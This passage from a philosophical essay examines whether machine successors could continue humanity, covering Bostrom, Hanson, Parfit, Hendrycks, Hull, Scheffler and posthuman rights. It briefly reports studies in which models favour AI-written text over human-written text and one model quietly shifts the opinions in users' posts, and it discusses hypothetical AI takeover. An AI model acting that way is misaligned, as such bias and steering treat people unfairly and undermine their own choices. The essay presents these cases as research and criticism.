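| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For products, humans clearly preferred the machine descriptions less often than the models did, which suggests that the descriptions weren't simply better. Laurito and colleagues think the most plausible explanation in some cases is a halo effect, in which the familiar style leads a model to rate whatever the text describes more highly. This could have some of the same effects as loyalty to other machines, though it isn't loyalty. People might have to pay for an AI to write their job applications to get a fair hearing, and AI agents might gradually stop dealing with humans if they came to do most of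 the buying and hiring.

The evidence for a large bias is strong only for products. The human sample was tiny, and the assistants could say they had no preference, which could have lowered their figures. The models are also old now, and developers who knew about the bias could train it out. They would have less reason to do so if their customers were also AIs.

### Bostrom's two futures

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that even if machines started out with good values, competition might remove most of what makes life worthwhile, even as civilisation became richer and more intelligent. He described two ways this could happen, without predicting either.

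One scenario begins with uploads. As people learn how minds work, they separate out individual abilities and sell them as services. An upload need not be good at arithmetic if it can hire an arithmetic module, and it need not manage its own life if another module can do so more efficiently. Uploads who insist on doing things for themselves lose business to those who don't. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules trading with each other. The economy would contain more intelligence than ever, but possibly no conscious beings.

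In Bostrom's other future, the inhabitants remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humans enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake, and these tastes helped our ancestors survive and find mates. They might not help in an economy of minds that can copy themselves. If they didn't, beings who spent every hour improving their output would multiply faster than those who sometimes stopped to play.

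A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose a group that spends nothing on play or art makes up 1 per cent of the population and grows by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of workers to everyone else is:

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*

The workers reach half the population when this equals 1, after about 470 years. If they doubled every year relative to the rest, as software might, it would take less than seven years. Starting from a much smaller group would not delay them much. If only one in a million lived this way at first, they would need about 1,400 years to reach half at the slow rate and 20 at the fast one.

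But the people who still played could keep growing in number even as their share of the population fell. In the slow case, they would be about 11,000 times as numerous by the time they became a minority. They would be in danger only when land, energy or computing power ran out and the workers could outbid them for what was left, though growth at these rates would bring such shortages fairly soon. The playful might also try working without rest until they had won and enjoying themselves afterwards, but it would never be safe to stop as long as new rivals could appear.

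Pleasure and consciousness may not be wasteful, either. Children learn through play, and scientists have made useful discoveries out of mere curiosity. Competition might preserve consciousness if it is the workspace that Dehaene and Naccache describe, because it would then help with complex reasoning. Bostrom considered a similar hope for art and humour, which may have evolved partly because they are hard to fake and so reveal a capable mind. But he argued that advanced minds might have more efficient ways to prove their abilities, such as letting an independent auditor inspect them. His argument shows only that competition, which now rewards some of what we value, is not guaranteed to keep doing so.

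### One power to end the competition

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a single highest power that can make decisions for the whole world and that nobody can overthrow. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligence, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. It could ban beings who do nothing but work, or tax them and subsidise everyone else until ruthlessness gave no advantage. A country could not do this alone, because its less scrupulous neighbours would overtake it.

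In the slow example, an annual tax of just under 1 per cent of the workers' resources would cancel their advantage. A group that doubled every year relative to everyone else would have to give up half its resources each year, and would have less than seven years to notice and resist the tax before it became the majority. The tax would therefore take little if the power to impose it exists before fast copying begins, but it may be impossible to introduce afterwards.

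If a singleton went wrong, nobody could correct it. People have escaped bad governments by crossing a border, and other countries have sometimes defeated or outlasted those governments. With a cruel or stupid singleton, there would be nowhere to flee and no other country to defeat or outlast it. Even a kind one might preserve the moral mistakes of the generation that created it. For example, a singleton set up by the Victorians to protect their values might still be defending the British Empire today.

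Carlsmith's preference for a balance of power counts against a world government. A treaty limited to the copying of minds, with inspectors but no wider powers, would be a reasonable compromise. It would be less dangerous than a world government and might be enough, provided its members could detect cheats while there were still few of them.

Dan Hendrycks, who warned that selection would favour selfish AIs, has since proposed giving machines their own reasons to care about us. In *Eigenism* (2026), he suggests that an AI which shares long and particular histories with certain people could come to count their flourishing as part of its own interest. This could make one generation of machines friendlier. But he says such ties tend to weaken as information passes through updates and successive versions, so they are poor protection over hundreds of generations.

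### Hanson's comparison with our descendants

Robin Hanson thinks people who fear that machines' values will drift should fear the same of humans. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants would soon have values very different from ours, even without AI, and they would be more powerful than we are. They would be "unaligned" by the standard that people apply to machines.

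Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, says people fear AIs more than future humans partly because they are prejudiced against metal minds and partly because they fear change. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge as saying that worried people wrongly think AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone or create a worthless future. Hanson says that people who make this distinction can say little about why future humans would keep more of what we value.

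Hanson is right about how far values have moved. Many educated people in ancient Athens saw nothing wrong with slavery, and they would be appalled by much of what we consider decent. But if our descendants might lose everything we care about, that is a reason to worry about them too, and it doesn't make the machines any safer. His argument is therefore strongest against people who accept any amount of drift in humans and none in machines. There are at least three reasons to treat human and machine drift differently.

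Hanson concedes the point about speed most readily. He calls it implausible that a single AI would suddenly improve itself and conquer the world, but he admits that such a takeover would be faster than ordinary cultural change and less likely to respect the property of "obsolete humans". A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* argued more generally that AI speeds up all change, including the drift of values. Slow change lets people adjust and undo what turns out badly.

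Hanson's assumption about pace also makes AI hard to leave out. The world economy grows at around 3 per cent a year, and at fifty times that rate it would double about every nine months. Children take nearly twenty years to grow up, so it is hard to see how human workers could sustain such growth. Machines or uploads would have to do most of the work, so the very rapid drift that Hanson calls our default future would mostly involve AI.

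Shared biology is the explanation that Hanson says his critics lack. Ancient Athenians disagreed with us about slavery, but they loved their children, mourned their friends and laughed at rude jokes. Every human generation has been born with much the same body and brain, and this has limited how far any culture's values could change. The limits are loose enough to have allowed human sacrifice and genocide, but no culture has ever cared only about a single arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips.

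An AI learns from human writing, which gives it some human tastes without the body that produced them, and nothing keeps later versions close to those tastes. Developers can retrain a model in weeks, and a future AI might train its successors on text written by other AIs. Uploads and heavily enhanced humans could also escape the limits a body places on their desires, once they could edit those desires themselves. This reason therefore applies to people with ordinary bodies but not to anyone who can redesign themselves, so it offers no special reassurance to those who hope to become posthuman.

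Whether people take part in a change of values also matters. Those who lived through the abolition of slavery or the campaign for women's votes could argue about the change, and they raised the next generation. We judge change much more harshly when outsiders impose it, as when colonial governments took children from their families to make the children forget their language. A takeover by machines would resemble the colonial case, even if the machines shared some of our tastes.

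A gradual change would be harder to classify, because people can take part without knowing it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to improve people's posts on controversial topics. One of Google's models shifted the opinions in the posts on every topic tested, usually making them more favourable. Models expressed a positive view of atheism when asked, but tended to make people's posts more hostile to it. The study did not show that readers changed their minds. But if millions of people let AI polish their writing, public opinion could drift in a direction that neither they nor the developers chose.

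Hanson would answer that people never really chose their future. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that progress happened partly because they didn't. He may be right that few people could foresee the results of the printing press. But they could still complain about a change once it arrived, and sometimes reverse it, as Americans did when they repealed Prohibition. Keeping that ability matters more than being able to predict what their grandchildren will think.

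## Would successors be a continuation of us?

Whether successors would be a continuation of us is a separate question from whether they would share our values. The answer about continuity may be different for a person who hopes to become a successor than for humanity as a whole.

### What it takes for a person to survive

Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological account, usually called animalism, you are an animal, so you exist for exactly as long as that organism stays alive. *Another Argument for Animalism* warns against softening this to the claim that you have a body that is an animal, as if you lived inside it.

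On the psychological account, you survive as whoever carries on your memories, character and plans. The connection can be indirect. A woman of eighty may have forgotten being eight, but she remembers being fifty, when she still remembered her first school. Minsky (1994) took this side in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, writing that you could not exchange your brain for another and remain the same person, because you would lose the knowledge and processes that make up your identity.

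Each account has trouble with a case that the other handles well. Suppose surgeons moved the upper part of your brain, with all your memories, into another body. Most people would expect to wake up in the new body, but an animalist has to say that you stayed behind and lost only an organ. The psychological account has trouble with the start of life. Each of us seems once to have been a foetus, but a foetus has no memories or plans to carry forward, so the account seems to imply that nobody was ever a foetus.

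The two accounts disagree about most ways of becoming a machine. In Moravec's operation, which replaces the brain a little at a time, an animalist could regard the first artificial neurons as replacement parts, like an artificial hip. But on the animalist's view, the patient dies when the abandoned body dies, and whoever wakes up in the new body is someone else. On the psychological account, the patient survives the whole operation. The accounts usually disagree in the same way about a scan that destroys the brain and starts a copy elsewhere. However, some defenders of the psychological account think that memories must pass on through the same brain, so they would agree with the animalist that the patient does not survive the scan.

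If the scan leaves the original unharmed, the animalist can easily say that you are the original and the other person is a copy. This case is harder for the psychological account, because the copy also remembers your childhood and intends to finish your novel. You can't be both people, since they could live in different cities. Many philosophers therefore add a rule that you survive only if there is exactly one candidate. The rule has an odd result when a scan destroys your brain. You survive if one copy wakes up, but if a technician in the next room starts a second copy by mistake, you die, even though the first copy is no different.

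### Parfit on what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They could not both be Parfit. Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and the success of both can hardly be as bad as death. What matters must therefore be a relation he could have to two people at once.

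He called it Relation R, and it has two parts. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, like the old woman's link to her childhood. Parfit thought connectedness was the more important of the two.

Parfit's best-known example is a machine that records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, while another machine builds a replica on Mars. He concluded that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live, during which he can talk to his replica. Parfit thought this was about as good too, though he admitted that his view was hard to believe.

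If Parfit is right, gradual replacement is no better than a quick scan of the same accuracy, because the resulting mind has the same psychological connections to the original person either way. Going slowly helps the surgeon check the work and may calm the patient. The resulting mind would still have to be conscious, which neither method can guarantee.

Parfit's view also implies that even a perfect upload might not preserve a person for long. Suppose a mind loses 1 per cent of its remaining connections to its starting point each year, as it forgets things and changes its plans. It would keep 37 per cent of them after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. An ordinary person dies long before that, but an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through five centuries in six months, and could lose almost all its connections to the original person in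 that time. To last, uploads would have to slow down or protect their old memories and aims, which competition would make harder.

### Putting numbers on connectedness

Parfit used Relation R to undermine egoism and defend utilitarianism, as Hendrycks notes in *Eigenism*. If the line between me now and me in forty years is not very deep, the line between me and you may not be either. Hendrycks draws a different conclusion. He thinks you should care about each being in proportion to how connected you are to it, so the value of an outcome to you is:

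*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of a being *i*, and *c*(*i*) is its connectedness to your "pattern", which includes your memories, values, skills and relationships. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*. Hendrycks favors a position between these two.

He measures connectedness by dividing the credit for each piece of the pattern among those who carry it. If the pieces are independent of each other, the formula is fairly simple:

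*c*(*i*) = (1/*H*) × Σ *H*(*X*) / *n*(*X*)

*H* is the size of the whole pattern, *H*(*X*) is the size of a piece *X*, and *n*(*X*) is the number of beings that carry it. The sum covers every piece that *i* carries.

Suppose a woman's pattern has 100 units. Forty are private memories that only she has. She shares the other sixty with nine people, so each of those units has ten carriers.

| Case | Credit for private pieces | Credit for shared pieces | Connectedness |
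|---|---|---|---|
| An upload replaces her | 40 | 60/10 = 6 | 0.46 |
| An AI is one of the ten carriers of the shared part only | 0 | 60/10 = 6 | 0.06 |
| She and an upload live side by side | 40/2 = 20 | 60/11 ≈ 5.5 | about 0.25 each |

The woman scored 0.46 before anyone scanned her. An upload that replaces her gets the same score, so Hendrycks agrees with Parfit that the destruction of the original body need not be a loss. He disagrees with Parfit about the case where the woman and the upload both live on. Her score drops to 0.25 when someone switches on the upload, although nothing has happened to her. In Parfit's scheme, her links to herself tomorrow would be just as strong as before.

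Hendrycks thinks the drop is right because it reflects how much of the pattern depends on her. If the world's last thousand copies of *Hamlet* were in a warehouse, shredding 999 of them would leave the play intact. He concludes that deleting identical copies of an AI is more like closing browser tabs than killing. But if the same reasoning applies to people, killing the woman painlessly a minute after the scan would not damage her pattern. Hendrycks wants to protect living people because each is the densest carrier of their own pattern, but just after a perfect scan, the upload is equally dense.

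The woman could reasonably object that she has a future to lose. An animalist would call the killing murder, and no one has shown that animalism is false, so making the copy and letting the original live out her life would be much safer. The objection also gets stronger as the two diverge, because killing either would then destroy memories that exist nowhere else. If each forms 20 units of new private memories, the woman scores about 0.38 on her new pattern of 120 units and the upload scores 0.21.

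### Heirs to a person and heirs to a culture

In the example, the AI holds 60 per cent of the woman's pattern but scores only 0.06. Hendrycks has a good reason to discount shared pieces, since otherwise all English speakers would be closely connected to one another. But the discount also makes an heir to our culture count as only weakly connected to any one of us.

Hendrycks estimates that a typical person carries 58 per cent of their own pattern, a spouse 9 per cent, an only child 8.5 per cent and a best friend 2 per cent. A conscious AI companion that had shared the person's life would carry 7 per cent. All eight billion strangers together carry about 0.7 per cent, so machines that inherited only what strangers have in common with the person would preserve less than a hundredth of that person. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, and they rest on guesses about how long people spend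 together and how fast memories fade.

The result is very different if the pattern is humanity's. Hendrycks holds that communities have patterns too, made up of laws, civic memory, mutual trust and local history. Languages, laws and songs do little to distinguish one person from another, but they are a large part of what a community has to pass on. Suppose they make up 80 of humanity's 100 units, and the other 20 exist only in the habits and relationships of living people. If humans died out and a billion machines carried all 80 units, each machine would have a tiny score, but together they would score 0.80, because the formula divides credit among the carriers without reducing the total.

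This matters for Hendrycks's claim that his measure protects humanity from replacement. He starts from Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the idea that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, flourishing one, because its total wellbeing is higher. In Hendrycks's version, a hundred trillion barely happy AIs outweigh a billion joyful humans. An appendix works out what happens when *M* such newcomers join a community of *N* flourishing members. The newcomers have only generic things in common with the community, which make up a fraction *g* of its pattern. The change in value to the community from that overlap is about:

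*M*/(*N* + *M*) × *g* × (*w*new − *w*old)

Say *g* is a tenth, there are ten newcomers for every member, and wellbeing is 1 for newcomers and 10 for members. The community's value falls from 10 to about 9.2. Adding more newcomers makes things slightly worse, whereas a utilitarian would eventually welcome them.

This is a good answer to the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not cover what successionists propose. Hendrycks's newcomers are barely happy and join a community that goes on living, whereas Shiller's artificial creatures would be happier than we are and would replace us. If the newcomers had a wellbeing of 20, the same formula would give a gain of about 0.9. If heirs who carried a share *k* of our pattern replaced us entirely, the outcome would score higher than our survival whenever their wellbeing was more than 1/*k* times ours. Heirs who carried a tenth of the pattern would have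 to be more than ten times as well off as we are, while those who carried 80 per cent would have to be more than a quarter better off.

Hendrycks can reply that mass-produced AIs would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. This reply is strong for such AIs but much weaker for machines trained on everything humans have written. He also wants AIs to form lasting relationships and take on roles in society before they get much autonomy, which by his own reasoning would make them better replacements. Anyone who opposes replacement no matter how happy the successors would be needs a different argument, such as Cohen's, which favours keeping valuable things that already exist.

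### Is humanity a lineage?

Hendrycks treats humanity as a body of information, but most biologists think of a species differently. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that a species is a particular historical thing, located in space and time, rather than a class that anything with the right features can join.

Gold is a class, so an atom with the right atomic number is gold whether it comes from Earth or Andromeda, as the blog post *what is an individual* explains. But Hull holds that creatures biologically identical to us on a planet called Arcturus V would not be *Homo sapiens*, because they would have a different ancestry. He argues that selection works only if each generation descends from the last, so the members of a species must be connected to each other and cannot be scattered around the universe. *Consilience Historicity and the Species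 Problem* (2019) restates this argument. Some philosophers reply that species are kinds, united by clusters of traits that tend to occur together, but Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, reports that Hull's position remains dominant, at least among biologists.

On this view, machines built from scratch are not human, however humanlike they are, even if they tell jokes and grieve for their friends. A baby who will never speak is fully human because she was born to human parents. Uploads would probably not be human, since scanning a brain is not a way of having children.

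On Hull's view, our descendants could also lose language, music and any interest in each other and still belong to our branch of the tree of life, unless the branch had split into new species by then. Keeping the lineage going therefore doesn't guarantee that anything we care about will last. A break in the lineage doesn't always seem to matter either. Moravec told Wired in 1995 that robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. Suppose humans died out and machines later grew new ones from stored genetic records. On a strict reading of Hull, these people would not belong to our species, because the chain of births had broken. But they would presumably call themselves human, and the broken chain seems a poor reason to disagree.

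Hull was explaining what a species is, not claiming that species membership is what we should want to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* distinguishes several senses of "human", and membership of a species is only one of them. Anyone who shares Williams's loyalty to humanity has to decide which sense they mean.

### Is humanity a culture?

Alternatively, we can think of humanity as a culture that machines could inherit. Minsky complained that ethics has focused on individuals, as though only they had value, and has neglected larger beings such as the sciences and the "super-persons" we call cultures. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, thought the inheritance had already begun. He wrote that the first tools were nothing like us, but that many now resemble us and are beginning to have minds.

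This alternative can keep the best part of Hull's theory, the idea of a lineage. Hull extended that idea to all kinds of objects, according to *david hulls philosophy*. Italian, for example, descends from Latin through an unbroken series of speakers. An AI that learns from human writing descends from human culture in a similar way, while an alien machine that happened to write sonnets would not. So people who want our culture to continue can require real descent rather than accept any machine that resembles us.

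A culture can survive the people who made it. When Rome conquered Greece, the Romans adopted Greek drama, philosophy and gods, and the Greeks survived as a people. If the Romans had killed every Greek and kept the plays, much of Greek culture would have survived, but the Greeks would still have lost their lives.

Machines would also inherit mainly what people wrote down or recorded, which is only part of a culture. A machine might know the rules of cricket and the score of every match without wanting to play. A tradition continues only if someone still cares about it for something like the original reasons. So cultural continuity depends partly on whether human values survive in the machines, and it cannot make up for the loss of those values.

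### Are they our children?

People who welcome machine successors often compare them to children. Children differ from their parents and outlive them, and most parents consider that a good thing. Minsky, who called future robots our children, saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

Most of Minsky's article, however, is about people replacing their own organs and brains part by part until they are machines. If that worked, the successors would be the same people, not their children. Minsky also describes new minds that people would design from scratch, and the comparison with children has to fit these "mind-children". He says we could design them to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem to them about as long as a year. At that speed, an eighteen-year childhood would last nine and a half minutes. Parents shape their children over years in which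 the children need them, and it is hard to see what could replace those years. Minsky asks who should decide what mind-children are like and how many there should be, but he doesn't answer.

Sutton told Patel that "it's our choice" whether to call AIs our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He found this puzzling, because people hold their view so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice. He is partly right. Parents who adopt a child choose to make someone their own, and the relationship is no less real for having begun with a decision. But adoption works because the parents then bring the child up, and the child usually comes to love them. Merely calling someone your son changes very little. We can choose what to call AIs and how to treat them, but we cannot settle how they will treat us just by making that choice.

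As Patel's reply about the Nazis implies, proving that AIs were our offspring would not make it safe to hand them power. When Patel asked Sutton to imagine a future generation of more capable humans, Sutton asked whether he meant that we might be like Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. The example is not reassuring, because Neanderthals were mostly a side branch and died out after our ancestors reached their territory. Many living people inherited about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

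Patel also compared AI to children, and suggested bringing it up as good parents would. They try to raise children who will behave well if they ever have power, without planning for their son to become president or their daughter to run Intel. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values we could all agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton accepted that teaching general principles was reasonable, and added that children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents.

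This is probably the best use of the comparison, because it gives AI developers a goal without assuming they have already met it. It also shows how much they would have to get right. Human parents start with a baby who has much the same needs and feelings as they do, and if they fail, the rest of society can usually contain the damage. Developers would have neither advantage with a superintelligence. Children also don't normally need their parents to leave. They find homes of their own and inherit the family house when their parents die, whereas machine successors might want land and resources that we were still using.

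### Living for the people who come after us

Continuity matters to people alive now, even though they will not live to see it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do makes sense only if others live after us. He calls these later lives the "collective afterlife".

In Scheffler's main thought experiment, you will live a long and normal life, but you know all along that an asteroid will kill everyone thirty days after your death. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* recounts Scheffler's view that this knowledge would be devastating. You might give up looking for a cure for cancer, because there would soon be nobody to cure, or stop work on a great painting that nobody would be left to see. Yet nothing bad would have happened to you, so Scheffler infers that the value of our lives depends on more than our own experiences.

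In his second case, people become unable to have children. Everyone lives out a normal life, but the last generation knows that it is the last. Scheffler expects people to despair here too. Shiller proposes a very similar end for humanity, except that the last humans would have artificial successors. Shiller counts on humanity dying out in relative comfort. If Scheffler is right about how people would feel, that comfort depends on whether the last humans could accept these successors as the ones who come after them.

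Danaher thinks artificial offspring could be a continuation of us. He defines them as beings we construct that are humanlike but not human, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. He argues that we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely, and that creating artificial offspring would do this more than having biological children does. The offspring would have to perceive the world much as we do, care about similar things and pursue similar plans. A close bond with their makers would be desirable but not required. He thinks they might provide a collective afterlife more reliably than our biological descendants because they should be much less vulnerable to disease.

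He claims that the existence of successors would make our present lives more meaningful. He does not claim that we are obliged to create them, or that they would have better lives than humans. He admits that readers who don't share Scheffler's reaction to doomsday are unlikely to be persuaded.

Danaher's conditions exclude most of the machines that people worry about. An AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips would do nothing for the painter. But his claim about probability is doubtful, because artificial offspring are good insurance against human extinction only if they are unlikely to cause it. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. If artificial offspring had the same chance, and their risks were independent of ours, the chance that at least one of us lasted would be 96 per cent. But suppose creating them lowered humanity's chance to 60 per cent,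 and they had only a 50 per cent chance of being humanlike enough to count. The chance of a suitable afterlife would then be 76 per cent, which is lower than if nobody had built them.

Artificial offspring could also fail to provide a collective afterlife if we were mistaken about what they are. Danaher notes Scheffler's point that the prospect of taking a pill that made us falsely believe in a collective afterlife would not persuade us that our lives would keep their value. If artificial offspring behaved like people but felt nothing, the last humans might die content, but they would be relying on a false belief, like someone who had taken the pill.

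Even ideal offspring would save only some of our projects. Mathematicians could leave their proofs to machines that enjoyed mathematics, and novelists might find better readers than they have now. But Danaher wants his artificial offspring to be free of human diseases, so they would have no use for a cure for cancer. The work of a midwife who trains apprentices, or of a couple who restore a farmhouse hoping their grandchildren will live there, would also lose its point. All of this work would keep its point if biological humans lived on beside the machines.

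## Would humanity remain one?

If biological humans lived on beside their successors, the world would contain at least two kinds of people. Bernal considered such a split in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He expected some humans to replace most of their bodies with machinery and settle in space, and he gave a future roughly like this "about an even chance". He doubted that everyone would take part, because evolution seldom transforms a whole population, and he noted that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it.

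Aristocracies had often moved ahead of everyone else, but the rest had always caught up. Bernal thought this was because aristocrats differed only superficially from other people and did not keep advancing. He expected scientists who altered their own bodies to keep advancing, and their physical differences to separate them from unaltered humans. He guessed that experts and people who thought like them, about a tenth of the world's population, might split from the rest of humanity.

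Bernal saw two obstacles to this split. Science needed workers and talented recruits from the whole population, and scientists still felt that they belonged with everyone else. He expected both ties to weaken as scientific institutions grew rich and independent. If both kinds of human then stayed on Earth, the altered humans might reduce the unaltered population until it was no longer a nuisance. If the altered humans moved into space, they might treat the Earth as a "human zoo", run so cleverly that its inhabitants never noticed.

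### Four kinds of unity

Life in Bernal's zoo could be healthy and peaceful, so it isn't obvious what its inhabitants would have lost. That depends on what we mean by human unity. Humans are biologically one species, whose members can have children together. They are one moral community if they recognise each other as equals with the same basic rights, and one political community if they can together make decisions that bind everyone.

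Humans also share a form of life. Their similar bodies, needs and lifespans help them understand one another. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) quotes a 1963 speech about the Soviet Union in which John F. Kennedy pointed out that we all breathe the same air, cherish our children's future and are mortal. An upload would not breathe, might have no children and could keep backups in case it was destroyed.

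People have often had one kind of unity without another. Slave owners belonged to the same species as their slaves, and often had children with them, but denied them equal rights. Canadians and Kenyans accept each other as equals but have no common government.

At present, humans have biological unity and, broadly, a shared form of life. They have equal rights more in law than in practice. They have hardly any political unity, as Sutton states in his first premise. Since humanity has never been politically united, succession might take away the chance of political unity, but not the unity itself.

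| Future | One species | Equal rights | Deciding together | Shared form of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people upload and others don't | No | Doubtful | Harder than now | No |
| Everyone enhances themselves slowly, at the same pace | Probably | Yes | As now | Yes, but a new one |
| Humans hand power to an AI and stay as they are | Yes | Among humans | No | Yes |

Transformation is meant to keep people from falling behind machines, but it is also the most likely way to divide them. Altman argued that a merge would put everyone on one team, which is true only if everyone merges. In The Nation, Torres predicts that the technology industry's oligarchs will never let the masses join them. That is a guess about their motives, and mobile phones reached nearly everyone even though only the rich could afford them at first. But getting a phone late mattered much less than merging late would,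 because a phone in 1990 didn't let its owner think a thousand times faster than people without one.

### A thousand people, copied

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems. Employers would make as many copies as they liked of whoever did a job best. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan, and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks all ems would be copies of a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, with billions or even trillions of copies in each clan. A thousand people would be about one in eight million of those now alive.

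They would be an unrepresentative sample of humanity. Hanson expects ems to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and to work perhaps twelve hours a day. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans. If they did, every upload would come from a human, but together the uploads would preserve only a narrow part of human nature.

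Differences in speed would make it hard for humans and ems to share a way of life. A typical em would think a thousand times faster than a human, so a sentence that took you five seconds to say would seem to the em to last 83 minutes. Hanson expects ems to cluster into speed groups, each about eight times faster than the one below it, and thinks this would produce a class system.

Humans and ems could hardly share a democracy either. With one vote each, a single clan of a trillion copies would outvote all living humans by 120 to one. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, but votes weighted by speed might be feasible. Under that system, about eight million ems of typical speed would still have as many votes as all living humans.

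Uploads might become more united with one another than humans have ever been. Bernal imagined minds communicating so closely that the individual self would start to weaken. He was unsure whether they would form a single intelligence or many conflicting groups, but he thought the distances in space made many groups more likely.

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived, which now looks very unlikely. But his reasoning about copies applies to any digital mind. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of a few AI models, so a population of machines built from scratch could be at least as uniform as his clans.

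### Equal rights and a shared nature

In *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) argues that equality might be the first thing lost in efforts to escape our biology. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he did not include women or black people. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama says this depends on a belief that we all share a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. If some people changed that essence, he asks, what rights would they claim, and what rights would the people they left behind still have?

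In 1997, UNESCO's members unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*. According to Article 1, the human genome "underlies the fundamental unity of all members of the human ...". Yet Article 2 gives everyone a right to respect regardless of their genetic characteristics, and Article 3 acknowledges that the genome evolves, so a person with altered genes would seem to keep their rights. The declaration offers much less protection to an uploaded mind, which has no genome.

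The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the relationship between designed people and their designers. He argued that we can see our lives as our own, and each other as equals, partly because nobody chose our genes. A daughter can argue with her parents about how they raise her, but not with a genetic plan they settled before she was born. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Habermas feared that knowing about such a plan might undermine "the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings". He thought that if designing people became normal, humanity would have to understand itself differently.

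Annas and colleagues called species-altering experiments "potential weapons of mass destruction" because they feared violence between humans and posthumans. They expected parents who wanted better children to create a new species. The biologist Lee Silver had also predicted this, describing a future divided between the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Annas and colleagues thought the new species might consider ordinary humans savages, fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might see this coming and kill the posthumans first.

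They drafted a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, under which countries would outlaw human cloning and genetic changes that children could inherit. Countries that joined could not exempt themselves from any part of it. They conceded that cloning might be justified in an extreme case, such as a catastrophe that left everyone sterile. The draft covers only embryos, reproductive cells and pregnancies, so it would not ban uploading.

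### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Bostrom replies to Annas and colleagues that people already differ greatly in strength and intelligence, and that laws and institutions prevent groups of citizens from enslaving or killing each other. The tallest 90 per cent could in principle gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, he argues, but they don't. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species, and expects a continuum of differently modified people that would overlap with unmodified ones.

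The comparison with height works because tall people gain little from being tall. Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of friends, and this gives everyone a reason to want laws. A group that thought a thousand times faster and kept backups of themselves might not have that reason. A continuum is also more plausible for genes than for uploads. If Hanson is right that upload speeds would cluster, people in different clusters would have trouble even holding a conversation. Bostrom's reply therefore works for modest enhancement. He himself makes an exception for beings powerful enough to take over the planet, and says their creators would have to make sure they were humane.

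He replies to Fukuyama that giving some people equal status doesn't take it away from others. Western societies have extended it to men without property, women and non-white people, and he thinks they could extend it to posthumans too. This is a good argument that we could accept posthumans as equals, but it is less reassuring about whether they would accept us. Earlier excluded groups could fight or withhold their work, whereas posthumans might need nothing from us.

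Bostrom replies to Habermas that a woman whose parents chose her genes would have as much choice over her life as one whose genes were left to chance, and perhaps more if her parents had increased her abilities. This answers the worry about her freedom, but Habermas was also worried about equality. Her parents would have had a power over her that she could never have over them. The imbalance would be much larger for a digital mind, because its owner could keep editing it throughout its life.

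### Could better minds outrank us?

Bostrom hopes posthumans would join a community of equals. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks they could not rightly claim a higher status than that. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out Buchanan's view before disputing it. Buchanan follows Kant in defining persons as beings who can act on reasons and hold each other accountable. He treats this capacity as a threshold, so any being that has it is a person, and having more of it makes no difference. On this view, a brilliant judge has no greater right to life than a neighbour who reasons badly. Enhancement could likewise make someone wiser or more admirable but couldn't raise their moral status.

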